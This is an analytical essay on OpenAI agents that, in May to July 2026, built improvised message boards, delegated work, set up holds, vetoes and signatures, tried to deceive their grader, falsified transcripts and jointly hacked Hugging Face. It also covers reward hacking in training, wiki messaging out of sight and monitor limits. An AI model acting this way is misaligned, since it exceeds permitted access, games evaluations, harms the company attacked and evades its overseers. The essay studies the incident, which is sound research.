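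The agent had noticed that there were "too many duplicate efforts", and it decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

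This was a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but the agent did not run the board. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became active. It played only a minor part in directing the attack on Hugging Face, where two other agents, JAN183411 and LILY, took the lead and assigned agents to different "lanes" of work. The investigators consider the 10% figure uncertain because they got it by comparing the results of two methods of identifying assignments.

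The agents divided the work among themselves without being assigned roles, although OpenAI had trained its models to delegate in other settings. Their roles became quite specialised. Some agents "owned" a project and were responsible for its progress, while recruiters looked for members willing to take part in risky experiments. A few agents traded favours, but this was a very small part of the activity. Most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

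Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the group ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents they considered the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept using its formats and introduced signed messages the next day. The conventions therefore did not depend on the agents that had led the largest projects.

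### Holds and vetoes

The agents shared files and equipment, so one agent could easily ruin another's work. To prevent this, they used HOLD and VETO, and they used GO to tell others they could continue. Some shared files had an owner, and only the owner was supposed to change them.

A file that one team needed disappeared, and its owner, agent B, did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only B was supposed to write to the file. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it reasoned. It recalled that agent C had once waited a while and then acted in an emergency, and decided to follow that precedent. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off making changes itself.

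D weighed a rule against its purpose and used an earlier case to decide how much notice to give. People do this too, and training data describes it, so the idea may not be new. But the earlier case came from the group's own history, which no training data could have contained.

In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none, and went ahead. Silence counted as consent in both cases, but only D gave the others a realistic chance to object. The group had no minimum notice period that every member accepted, so an agent could follow the rule while giving the others too little time to object.

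The agents also could not count on others to respect a hold. One agent found that someone had changed shared code despite its hold, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. OpenAI quotes another that complained about an agent whose programs were blocking its work: "They ignored our pause requests." But some agents kept to a hold even when they saw others breaking it. One reasoned that many agents were violating a hold but that it could still comply.

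Neither OpenAI nor the investigators calculated how often agents respected holds. These cases show that some members expected one another to keep the rules, which is part of the definition of an institution, but they do not show how reliably members kept them. To find out, someone would have to identify every hold in the records and check what the agents that read it did next.

### Signed messages

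Any agent could post under any name. Around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off something unintended. A different agent worried that impersonation might also be deliberate, because the board had no way to confirm who had written a message.

Within about half an hour, an agent called CDA had introduced cryptographic signatures. To sign messages, an agent creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It signs each message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. CDA announced that future GO messages would need a signature. Checking the signature could confirm that a message came from the agent that had published the key under that name, but not that the agent was trustworthy.

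By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. All 19 keys appeared within about two and a quarter hours. At least one agent created its keys after seeing CDA's example and planned to use them only for important messages. Several agents checked signatures before acting, but another considered whether to verify a signature and then ran the script without doing so.

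Signatures are standard in computing, and the agents almost certainly knew about them from training. But they adopted signatures only when they ran into a problem that signatures solve. A signature is also of little use unless other agents check it. Moltbook's agents had a similar worry about who had written a piece of software when they adopted the word "isnad". The July agents went further by building a working signature system and using it to decide which orders to follow.

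### Testing a shared belief

The computers the agents worked on sometimes restarted unexpectedly. On the morning of 9 July, an agent described a restart and asked whether others had seen the same thing and could cause it. The others were interested because some of their plans for deceiving the grader depended on a restart.

An agent with little budget left agreed to try after another member urged it to. It announced the experiment and then sent no more messages. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

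One member then suggested that the restarts happened when a computer ran out of memory. Agents dropped this idea after several reported restarts without heavy memory use. Another agent's theory predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others quickly rejected it when the prediction failed. Finally, an agent wrote a program that posted a signal at regular intervals, so that the time the signals stopped would show the group exactly when a restart had occurred. Its signals stopped early on 12 July. The investigators think this revealed a minor detail of how restarts worked, but they did not have time to confirm it.

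The group gained little from this work, but it discarded some false explanations because members could observe restarts directly and report counterexamples. Their beliefs about the grader lasted longer because observations of it rarely reached the board.

Even with restarts, shared information could mislead agents. One agent saw a pattern in two large waves, predicted a third, and persuaded others to speed up their plans. The third wave did not come at the predicted time.

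### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Agents stopped running when they submitted their answers, but an agent called 49903 saw how the group might still learn about the grader. A member could leave behind a small program that would send a message to the board once grading began. A member that did this risked spoiling its own result and had nothing to gain, because it would no longer be running when the message arrived.

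This is the clearest example in the record of something one agent could not have done alone. A lone agent could never have received the message, however much time or computing power it had. The group's other achievements are harder to judge by this standard because nobody ran a single agent for comparison. Wijk and colleagues also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

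Several agents that were close to the end of their budgets tried the idea on 9 July. Some set off their programs by accident and had to apologise for the false alarms, but in a few cases the real grading triggered the messages. 49903, which had proposed taking risks for the group, removed a more ambitious version of the program shortly before submitting its own answer. It had estimated that the program would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%.

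On 10 July the founder's successor revived the project and told several agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Early the next day they recruited an agent that received suggestions and files from perhaps a dozen others. After it submitted its answer, its program sent back part of the command that started the grading. Later agents used this information to improve their own attempts.

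Some volunteers needed persuading. Agent KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned and had no score to lose, while the results could help hundreds of others. "Please honor commit," it wrote. KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness was a reason to continue. It appears to have decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent with a very large budget left decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that a sacrifice was therefore rational.

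These agents were wrong about their chances of passing, because the check on transcripts did not exist. A poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the flag it had seen. This shared mistake made the sacrifices seem much smaller than they were.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), the investigator calls this "peer altruism" and notes that agents did not try to free-ride on others' work. The term fits the agents that helped at a cost to themselves, but the reasoning of others sounds more like obedience. One wrote that its coordinator assumed it would make a sacrifice and that it should obey the collective. We also do not know how often agents gave up a real chance of passing, because the investigators describe cases without giving a total, and many volunteers had little budget left or thought they had already failed.

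### How nearly everyone joined the attack

The share of agents taking part in the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent gaining a first foothold early on 11 July. These percentages cover 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and they include some agents that may have helped only briefly. Of all the agents that ever used the board, about 700 of 1,200 (58%) took part.

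The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
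| Restarting the program named in the task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The board still mattered, because agents found the attack there and learned how to join it. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help, but hoped to find something useful and share it.

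The agents knew that they were not supposed to hack Hugging Face, but this rarely changed what they did. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, investigators found that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended, and that none had concluded that the hack was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

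Some agents did act on their doubts. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another kept exploring Hugging Face's systems but decided not to delete or restart anything. OpenAI quotes two more refusals but gives no total. It also says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the message it quotes shows only that an agent declined to join in.

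The group's rules could strengthen or weaken an ethical objection. When one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, it asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the email as social engineering (trying to manipulate a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent had paused because it did not think it should harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued.

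The agents also treated the board as an authority in other ways. One reasoned that it was free to try some login details because there was no hold on them. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. None did, and some reported their concerns to the board instead, even though its members were carrying out the attack.

### How far the record can be trusted

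Wijk and colleagues had unusually good evidence for a group of agents this size. They had an AI agent trace 100 randomly chosen messages, and it linked 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they had. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. But at least 96 transcripts contain entries that agents had successfully falsified. Those the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed more careful falsifications.

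The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions from an earlier post by the investigators, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records date from 7 July or later. The investigators mostly could not examine the agents' earlier or later activity. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the thoughts described in the report are paraphrased. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used free computing worth about $400,000. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future when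 making some of their decisions, but they stand by their findings.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the report by Wijk and colleagues objected that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice and supplied more data when the first set was inadequate. The transcripts available by the second visit covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, so the team could not have determined from that visit alone how complete the record was.

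The most serious weakness for questions about social organisation is how the team read the material. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so the team relied on AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. The team warns that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Until its third visit, the team also believed that PHASEONE was a stage in a project, but it was part of the names of two agents.

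Some findings depend less on the analysts' judgement, because a computer can test whether a signature matches a published key and count messages that use a mailbox or follow a fixed format. Claims about agents' motives, the importance of a coordinator or the reasons for a sacrifice need interpretation, and an analyst that sympathises with the agents is more likely to get them wrong. A second team could give the same transcripts to models from other companies and have people check a random sample of the results.

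Testing what the board contributed would be harder. The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. So they could not rerun the group without the board, or start it several times to see whether mailboxes, vetoes and sacrifices appeared again.

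## Where the OpenAI groups' behaviour came from, and what passed from one to the next

Other groups of OpenAI's agents had been finding places to exchange messages since May, before the July collective did, both on public websites and inside the company. If the July agents inherited the habit or learned it in training, their organisation was less spontaneous than it looks from a five-day record.

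### Four groups in ten weeks

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first internal message board to tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents it could not access. It tried to get around the restriction, failed, and happened to leave a file in an internal store of software packages. On 12 May, another agent needed a database file it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

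Agents also began to write on public wikis that week. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates their first test edits to 11 May and their first posts on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, to 24 May. These agents had web-research tasks, apparently with a time limit, and left answers for one another. TechSpot reports that some received questions others had already answered, so they could respond almost instantly. In the week from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) gives a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, although one agent may have used several names. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published these findings in September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*,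 writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

| Group | Dates in 2026 | Tasks | What happened to the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki agents | 11 May to 2 July, mostly 16–22 June | Web research | A moderator deleted some pages, but researchers could still collect thousands of messages |
| Users of the first internal board | 12 May to 4 July | Training tasks and, by late June, ExploitGym | OpenAI erased them on 6 July |
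| July collective | 8 to 13 July | ExploitGym | They stayed on the board |
| Later agents | After 13 July | Unclear | OpenAI disabled the board on 20 July |

The first internal board ended when heavy use by agents made the software store unavailable. By then, agents on the board were directing one another. In a transcript from 26 June, Wijk and colleagues found an agent that had just discovered the board and seemed to be discussing instructions from another agent that it described as coordinating.

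There may have been more groups. Volunteers kept finding other websites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

### What passed from one group to the next

The clearest case of one group learning from another came after the July collective's busiest days. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board, picked up the signature scheme from the first agents and sent many more signed messages. The investigators did not look into this further because it happened after 13 July. Some of the first agents may still have been running when the later ones arrived.

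Other customs may not have spread as well. The investigators' counts for the whole board include only about 390 more recognisable messages, such as questions, results and plans, than their counts up to 13 July, but about 6,600 more entries that they could not classify. The later agents may have written in new formats, or most of these entries may be pieces of files.

The July collective could not have read the first internal board, because OpenAI had erased it. But according to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the July activity was in training while that board existed. If the July agents inherited anything from the board's users, it probably came through the model's weights.

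The July agents showed no sign of remembering a board. The founder learned that it could create entries in the software store about seven hours before it used them to ask for help, and newcomers were often astonished to find the messages. The habit could still have come from training, which can make an idea more likely to occur to a model without giving it any memory of where the idea came from.

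The formats do not seem to have carried over. The May agents wrote plain notes in files, while the July agents wrote short entries that began with a label. About half the wiki accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but the July agents often named themselves after their tasks.

The wiki agents and the founder of the July board both used prefixes made of repeated z's, but for different reasons, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one group learned from the other. On 19 June the wiki agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach them last. Less than three weeks later, the founder of the July board began its first message with "zz", a prefix that put messages at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order.

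The wiki edits and the internal notes began within a day of each other. Many of the agents in training had no internet access, so they probably did not get the idea from the wikis. A shared cause, such as similar training, is more likely, but it is unclear whether the two groups ran on the same model.

It is also unclear how so many agents found the same German wiki, DSEWiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned in training to use that wiki, so new agents didn't have to search for it. Or similar agents with similar tasks may have run similar searches. Activity stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly on 1 July, on a different topic, which fits either explanation. OpenAI could test the explanations by blocking the wiki and asking versions of the model from before and after the busiest week where they would leave a message. If only the later version named DSEWiki, training would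 be the likely reason.

### Impossible tasks and persistence

Agents that can solve their tasks have little reason to look for help. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of those discussed on the July board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that agents with more reasoning effort joined the board more often. This may be partly because an agent that runs for longer has more chances to find the board.

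In May, too, the first notes came from agents that lacked something they needed. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's talk at a security conference that its researchers had given the models tasks that should have been impossible. OpenAI later wrote that it had not intended to create such tasks. The wiki agents show that a task need not be impossible to prompt such notes, since other agents had answers to share, and a time limit may have been enough.

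Researchers could isolate this cause by giving the same model a solvable and an unsolvable version of each task, with equal budgets and an empty shared folder. Some of the agents would also be able to report a broken task. Suppose agents with unsolvable tasks used the folder much more than agents with solvable ones, except when they could report the problem. Most of the behaviour would then be explained by agents persisting at tasks they could neither solve nor report. That would not explain why agents that expected to fail spent their remaining time helping others.

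### Rewards for using a board

OpenAI trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training could therefore reinforce the use of an accidental message board if attempts that used it scored higher. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts use a board, and 40% of them succeed, while 20% of the rest do. Then 4 of the 22 successful attempts used the board. If the model learned to imitate only successful attempts, the share that used the board would rise from 10% to about 18% after one round. If the board made no difference to success, the share would stay at 10%. This is selection in the sense of the Price equation, with attempts in place of agents.

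OpenAI's account partly supports this explanation. It reports that agents in training sometimes collaborated through improvised channels, and that this behaviour "was then reinforced during training". However, its evidence covers how often agents communicated, not whether those that did scored better. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

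Rewards could have caused that rise, but so could other changes during the run. The model was becoming more capable, and if the run overlapped with the first board's growth, later agents also had more to find and share. The flat overall rate suggests that training did not simply make agents more talkative.

The evidence is more direct for cheating in general. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software but instead obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. Another was rewarded after it changed the recorded time of a social media post by means the task had not provided. These cases show that training rewarded agents for going beyond their permitted tools, and the rate of such behaviour rose during training. Neither case shows that agents scored better because they used a message board.

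Rewards for using a board also cannot explain the first time an agent used one, because training can only reinforce a behaviour that already occurs for some other reason.

The simplest check would use OpenAI's existing records. For each training task, researchers could compare the scores of attempts that read the board with those that did not, at the same stage of training. But agents that look for a board may differ in other ways, so an experiment would be more convincing. OpenAI could train three copies of a model from the same starting point:

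- one with a board that agents can use;
- one with the same board, but with no reward for attempts that use it;
- one without a board.

Each copy would then attempt new tasks with access to an empty shared folder. If only the first copy started a board there, the rewards would be the cause.

### Training to work with other agents

OpenAI also deliberately trains its models to work together. An agent can use an official collaboration tool to start a few others, give them parts of its task and exchange information with them. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this training might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI has since said it believes the use of improvised channels began as a generalisation from this training.

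Agents that share a task have good reason to help one another and accept assignments, because they can all contribute to the same result. On the July board most agents had different tasks, so the same habits could lead them to do work that did not help them. This would explain the delegation and much of the apparent altruism. It could also explain why agents trusted strangers. In the official setting, a message from another agent is usually a legitimate part of the work, and OpenAI found that the July agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from others.

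OpenAI has not shown that this training caused the behaviour, but the hypothesis is easy to test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on collaborative tasks and the other on an equal amount of solitary work, then give both a shared folder without mentioning other agents. They should measure whether an agent leaves messages, whether it answers requests from agents it hasn't encountered before, and whether it still does so when helping takes time away from its own task. A model trained only to work alone might leave notes for itself but ignore requests from others. If both copies behaved alike, collaborative training would not be the cause.

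### Forms borrowed from human organisations

Language models learn from text in which people assign owners, hold votes and sign documents, so the July agents had many existing institutions to draw on. What they built is familiar, which is evidence that they drew on these institutions. Even their words for the group, "swarm" and "collective", are common in fiction and in writing about AI. The dispute over data leakage in the naming game also arose because language models learn from human text.

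This explanation accounts for the form of the customs better than for their timing. Models have been trained on text about mailboxes for years, but they don't create one in every shared folder. For a mailbox to become a custom, an agent also has to notice a problem that it would solve, and other agents have to start using it.

Human organisation is hard to remove from a model's training data, but researchers could instead describe the July agents' problems to single agents that had never seen the board. For example, they could ask how a thousand agents should leave messages in one overcrowded list, or how to tell who had written a message. If nearly every agent suggested mailboxes and signatures, the designs would have come from the model. Researchers could then give a group a problem that familiar solutions do not solve. If the group found a good solution that single agents rarely suggested,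 borrowing from human organisation would be a less convincing explanation.

### Interaction between the agents

Some of the agents' behaviour depended on what others had just done. One wiki agent posted a way around a restriction, and another reported using it 14 minutes later, according to TechSpot. In July, OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. One reasoned that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

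Agents can be influenced by a board without taking part in a society, because instructions may work equally well whether or not their author is still there. To separate reading from interaction, researchers could give agents with the same tasks one of four boards:

| Board | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No messages, and no other agents can write to it | What an agent does alone |
| A copy of an earlier board that never changes | The effect of information and instructions |
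| A live board whose replies come from unrelated tasks | The effect of apparent company |
| A live board with other agents working on related tasks | The effect of real interaction |

If agents adopted mailboxes, vetoes and shared projects just as often with the unchanging copy, they would mainly be following written examples. Finding out how the first examples arose would take a different test, in which researchers start many live boards from nothing and see which customs appear in each.

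The five explanations are compatible. Plausibly, difficult tasks made agents look for help, training made them willing to cheat and cooperate, and human writing supplied familiar designs. Interactions between the agents would then have determined which designs spread and which agents did what. The training explanations rest mostly on OpenAI's own analysis, which outside researchers have not been able to check.

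### Could a single agent have done as much?

Wijk and colleagues judged that a single long-lived agent would probably not have matched the group, but elsewhere they state without qualification that the agents reached milestones they "could not have achieved working on their own". The more cautious claim is easier to defend because nobody ran a controlled comparison.

One obvious advantage of the group was its size. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of making a particular discovery during its run. If 1,200 agents work without any contact, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

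1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

Some of the July discoveries may have been like this. OpenAI reports that two agents independently gained the same unauthorised access on 9 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that several agents had separately worked out how to falsify parts of their transcripts. Individual agents could take these steps on their own, but the board let hundreds of others use the results without repeating the work.

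The programs that reported on grading are a better reason to think the group mattered, since an agent could not receive the report after submitting its answer. But a large society isn't necessary for this. A series of agents that run one at a time and share a notes file could do it, if each left a program that wrote to the file and the next agent read the result. They could also carry out experiments that might end an agent's run. Both kinds of work require more than one run and a record that outlasts each run.

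A fair comparison would give the same total budget to each of these:

1. one agent that runs for as long as the budget allows;
2. a series of agents, each of which reads the notes of those before it;
3. many agents without contact, with the best result taken at the end;
4. many agents with a shared board.

If the fourth did no better than the second, an accumulating record would explain the achievement. If it did no better than the third, the number of attempts would explain it. Only an advantage over all three others would support the claim that the agents achieved more by working together at the same time.

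Researchers would also have to choose the measure of success beforehand. Judged by the score on OpenAI's version of the test, the July collective's main project achieved nothing, because agents could already have passed with the flags they had. OpenAI writes that the agents did this work "for no improvement on evaluation score".

A similar set-up already exists for mathematics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a public forum, private messages and a library of successful solutions, and the prompt forbade cheating. Researchers could rerun the same problems with one channel turned off at a time and compare how many the agents solved. This would test how much each channel helps, but not whether agents would create such channels unasked, because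 DeepMind provided them.

### A failure of system design?

A more ordinary reading is that the events resulted more from poor engineering than from anything to do with agent societies. OpenAI gave many agents access to the same writable storage, included tasks they could not complete, let some of them run for days and did not use the safeguards it applies to its products. Willison similarly criticises OpenAI's restrictions in the wiki case for relying on a naive assumption about how websites work.

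There is good evidence that the set-up mattered. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym evaluations with ChatGPT's system prompt and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using the first board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents and an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

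OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors to detect this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI's technical report calls the July incident "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. The full scale of the attack may have been unusual, but agents repeatedly started shared boards. They did so on public wikis, in training and again after OpenAI had erased the first internal board, so repairing one storage system would not have ended the habit.

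Poor design explains why the agents could communicate and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they used the opportunity to assign work and veto one another's plans. To separate the effects of the design from those of the model, researchers could put models from several companies into a sealed copy of the July environment. If all of them built similar boards, the environment would be the main cause. If only models with OpenAI's kind of training did, better isolation would still be necessary, but those models would have the same habit wherever a company used them.

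## Whether "society" or "civilisation" is the right word

Much of the public argument about the July agents has been about what to call them. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold their story in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, comparing the founder of the message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. Some critics replied that computer programs do not want anything, and others that the word "civilisation" excuses OpenAI from responsibility.

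### Patel's three civilisations

Patel's first civilisation is the agents that used OpenAI's internal board from May, the second is the July collective, and the third is the later agents that rediscovered the July board. No outside team has investigated the later agents, but Patel infers from OpenAI's report that they ran on a newer, more capable model. The report itself states that agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

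In this story each civilisation re-emerges "from the predecessor's ashes". That is accurate for the later agents, which could read what the July collective had written, but not for the July collective itself, which inherited no records or tools from the first board.

In an addendum, Patel defends the word "civilisation" by pointing out that over a thousand agents set up a secret channel, organised hierarchies and pursued shared goals, and that many knowingly gave something up for those goals. If an alien species behaved like this, Patel would have "no hesitation" in calling it a civilisation. However, unlike aliens that had never met us, language models can learn about mailboxes and vetoes from our books.

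An OpenAI researcher known as roon also defended the word, citing trade, accumulated technology, leadership and conflict. The July collective had all of these to some extent, though trade was a very small part of its activity. Any large company has them too, yet few people would call a company a civilisation. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, treats the difference as one of degree. To use that idea, one has to specify what varies by degree, and existing criteria for civilisation, culture and group agency can help.

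### The charge of anthropomorphism

In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth accuses Patel of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human. Seth argues that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope".

Every message came from a program, but nobody at OpenAI had written code for mailboxes or vetoes, just as nobody wrote gliders into the rules of the Game of Life. We can ask whether the agents kept shared rules without deciding whether they felt anything. Seth's objection is therefore stronger against Patel's "brave comrades", and against the claim that an agent was "delighted" by its brotherhood, than against the word "civilisation".

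According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Seth also worries that such language distracts from OpenAI's lax isolation of its agents, and that it may lead people to believe agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Calling a group a society doesn't imply consciousness or legal rights if the word refers only to rules that members learn and keep. Many readers will take it to mean more, so writers should define it.

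The economist Christian Catalini thinks the essay obscures the real cause. He thinks the agents were solving the kind of problem that training had repeatedly rewarded them for solving, not acting on a desire to escape or sacrifice themselves, and that competition between AI companies discourages researchers from spending time on security. This may well explain where the behaviour came from, but not what form it took. People form societies even though their upbringing explains much of what they do.

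Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with the research for Patel's essay, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without humanlike language. This is partly because models communicate in English, which makes their message board look like a conversation between people, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out. Investigators could reduce this effect by reporting only actions. Rather than writing that an agent respected another's ownership of a file, they would write that it held off changing the file, announced when it would do so, and went ahead after no objection appeared. Readers could still recognise the ownership rule without being told about the agent's feelings.

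In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke defends describing agents in human terms because it helps people predict what the agents will do. If the chess program Stockfish makes a puzzling move, it is more useful to know that it is protecting its king than that it is multiplying numbers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims in order to predict its behaviour.

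The intentional stance works well for the delegation and the sacrifices in July, but less well for the agents' apparent failure to tell anyone outside the group. If 700 people broke into a company's systems together, at least one would probably tell an outsider, but the investigators found no agent that tried to. Behaviour is also easy to explain after the event, so a fairer test would have two teams predict the results of a new sealed experiment. One team would treat the agents as people, and the other would use only what is known about their training. Each would estimate how many agents would share tools, ignore holds or report to a person.

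Venkatesh Rao suggests that the agents' own words can affect what they do even if the words are false. In his example, from an Isaac Asimov story, a robot called Cutie does its job well because it believes a "Master" demands it. Likewise, an agent wrote that it should obey the collective, and using that word may have changed its behaviour. Researchers could test this by replacing "collective" and "swarm" with neutral terms on a copy of the board and seeing whether fewer agents volunteer for risky experiments.

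### Colony, organ or tribe?

Ananthaswamy compares groups of AI agents to insects such as *Macrotermes* termites, which are a few millimetres long but build nests six or seven metres high. The comparison illustrates that a group can do far more than any of its members, but Ananthaswamy takes no position on what to call such groups. Termites build mostly by instinct and do not teach the next colony a better design, so impressive results are poor evidence of civilisation.

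billt (2026), in *Not a civilisation, an organ*, compares the agents to the cells of a kidney or spleen, which specialise in a task. This suits a group whose members nearly all ran on the same model, since an organ's cells share the same genes. billt argues that the agents had no motive beyond the task people had set, because they did not celebrate when they finished or ask what to do next. But an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not have done either. And an organ normally serves a body, while the July collective was not serving anyone at OpenAI.

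In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) describes ordinary agent swarms as a "prompt management strategy", in which a main program splits up a step and hands the parts to others. Newport later qualified this for the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had started the July agents separately and intended them to work alone, so no main program had divided up the work.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, like birds in a flock, while a tribe has a shared culture. In Morris's account, early humans first imitated their peers, which created norms. They then emulated prestigious members, which created ideals and made people willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Finally, they began to preserve old ways, which created institutions.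 Morris believes the July agents went through the same steps.

The record fits this only loosely. Shared message formats did come first, but agents were already risking their own results for the group on the morning of 9 July, before any of them had made a mailbox, and they were also using holds and vetoes by that day. Morris counts signatures among the institutions, but agents introduced them to solve a new problem, not to preserve an old custom. The later agents that kept signing messages are a better example. It is unclear whether agents followed coordinators because of the coordinators' prestige or would have accepted a clear assignment from anyone.

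Morris adds that a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray. The July collective probably had this weakness too, since its members often accepted goals from strangers.

### Childe's ten criteria

In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe listed ten features that set the earliest cities apart from villages. Others have since used the list as a test of civilisation.

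| Criterion | July collective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large, dense settlements | Partly met | About 1,200 agents shared one board, while Childe's Sumerian cities had 7,000 to 20,000 people |
| Full-time specialists who live on others' surplus | Partly met | Some agents specialised in coordinating or recruiting, but each used its own budget |
| Taxes or tithes | Not met | Agents shared files freely, and no agent collected a surplus |
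| Monumental public buildings | Not met | Agents built shared tools, but not as displays of wealth or power |
| A ruling class | Not met | Coordinators gave orders but did not take a larger share of anything |
| Writing | Met | The whole group depended on it, although the agents could already write |
| Exact sciences | Partly met | Agents tested theories about restarts, using methods they knew from training |
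| Sophisticated art | Unknown | The investigators do not report any art or a search for it |
| Regular long-distance trade | Not met | A few agents traded favours within the group |
| A state based on residence, not kinship | Partly met | Any agent that found the board could join, but the group could not reliably enforce its rules |

Most of the failures have the same cause. Specialists, taxes, monuments and rulers all depended on farmers growing more food than they ate. Unlike a farmer who gives away food, an agent that shares a tool still has it. The agents' scarce resource was their computing budget, which OpenAI set, and no agent is reported to have given part of its budget to another. A group of agents could therefore have a long and complicated history without taxes or a ruling class.

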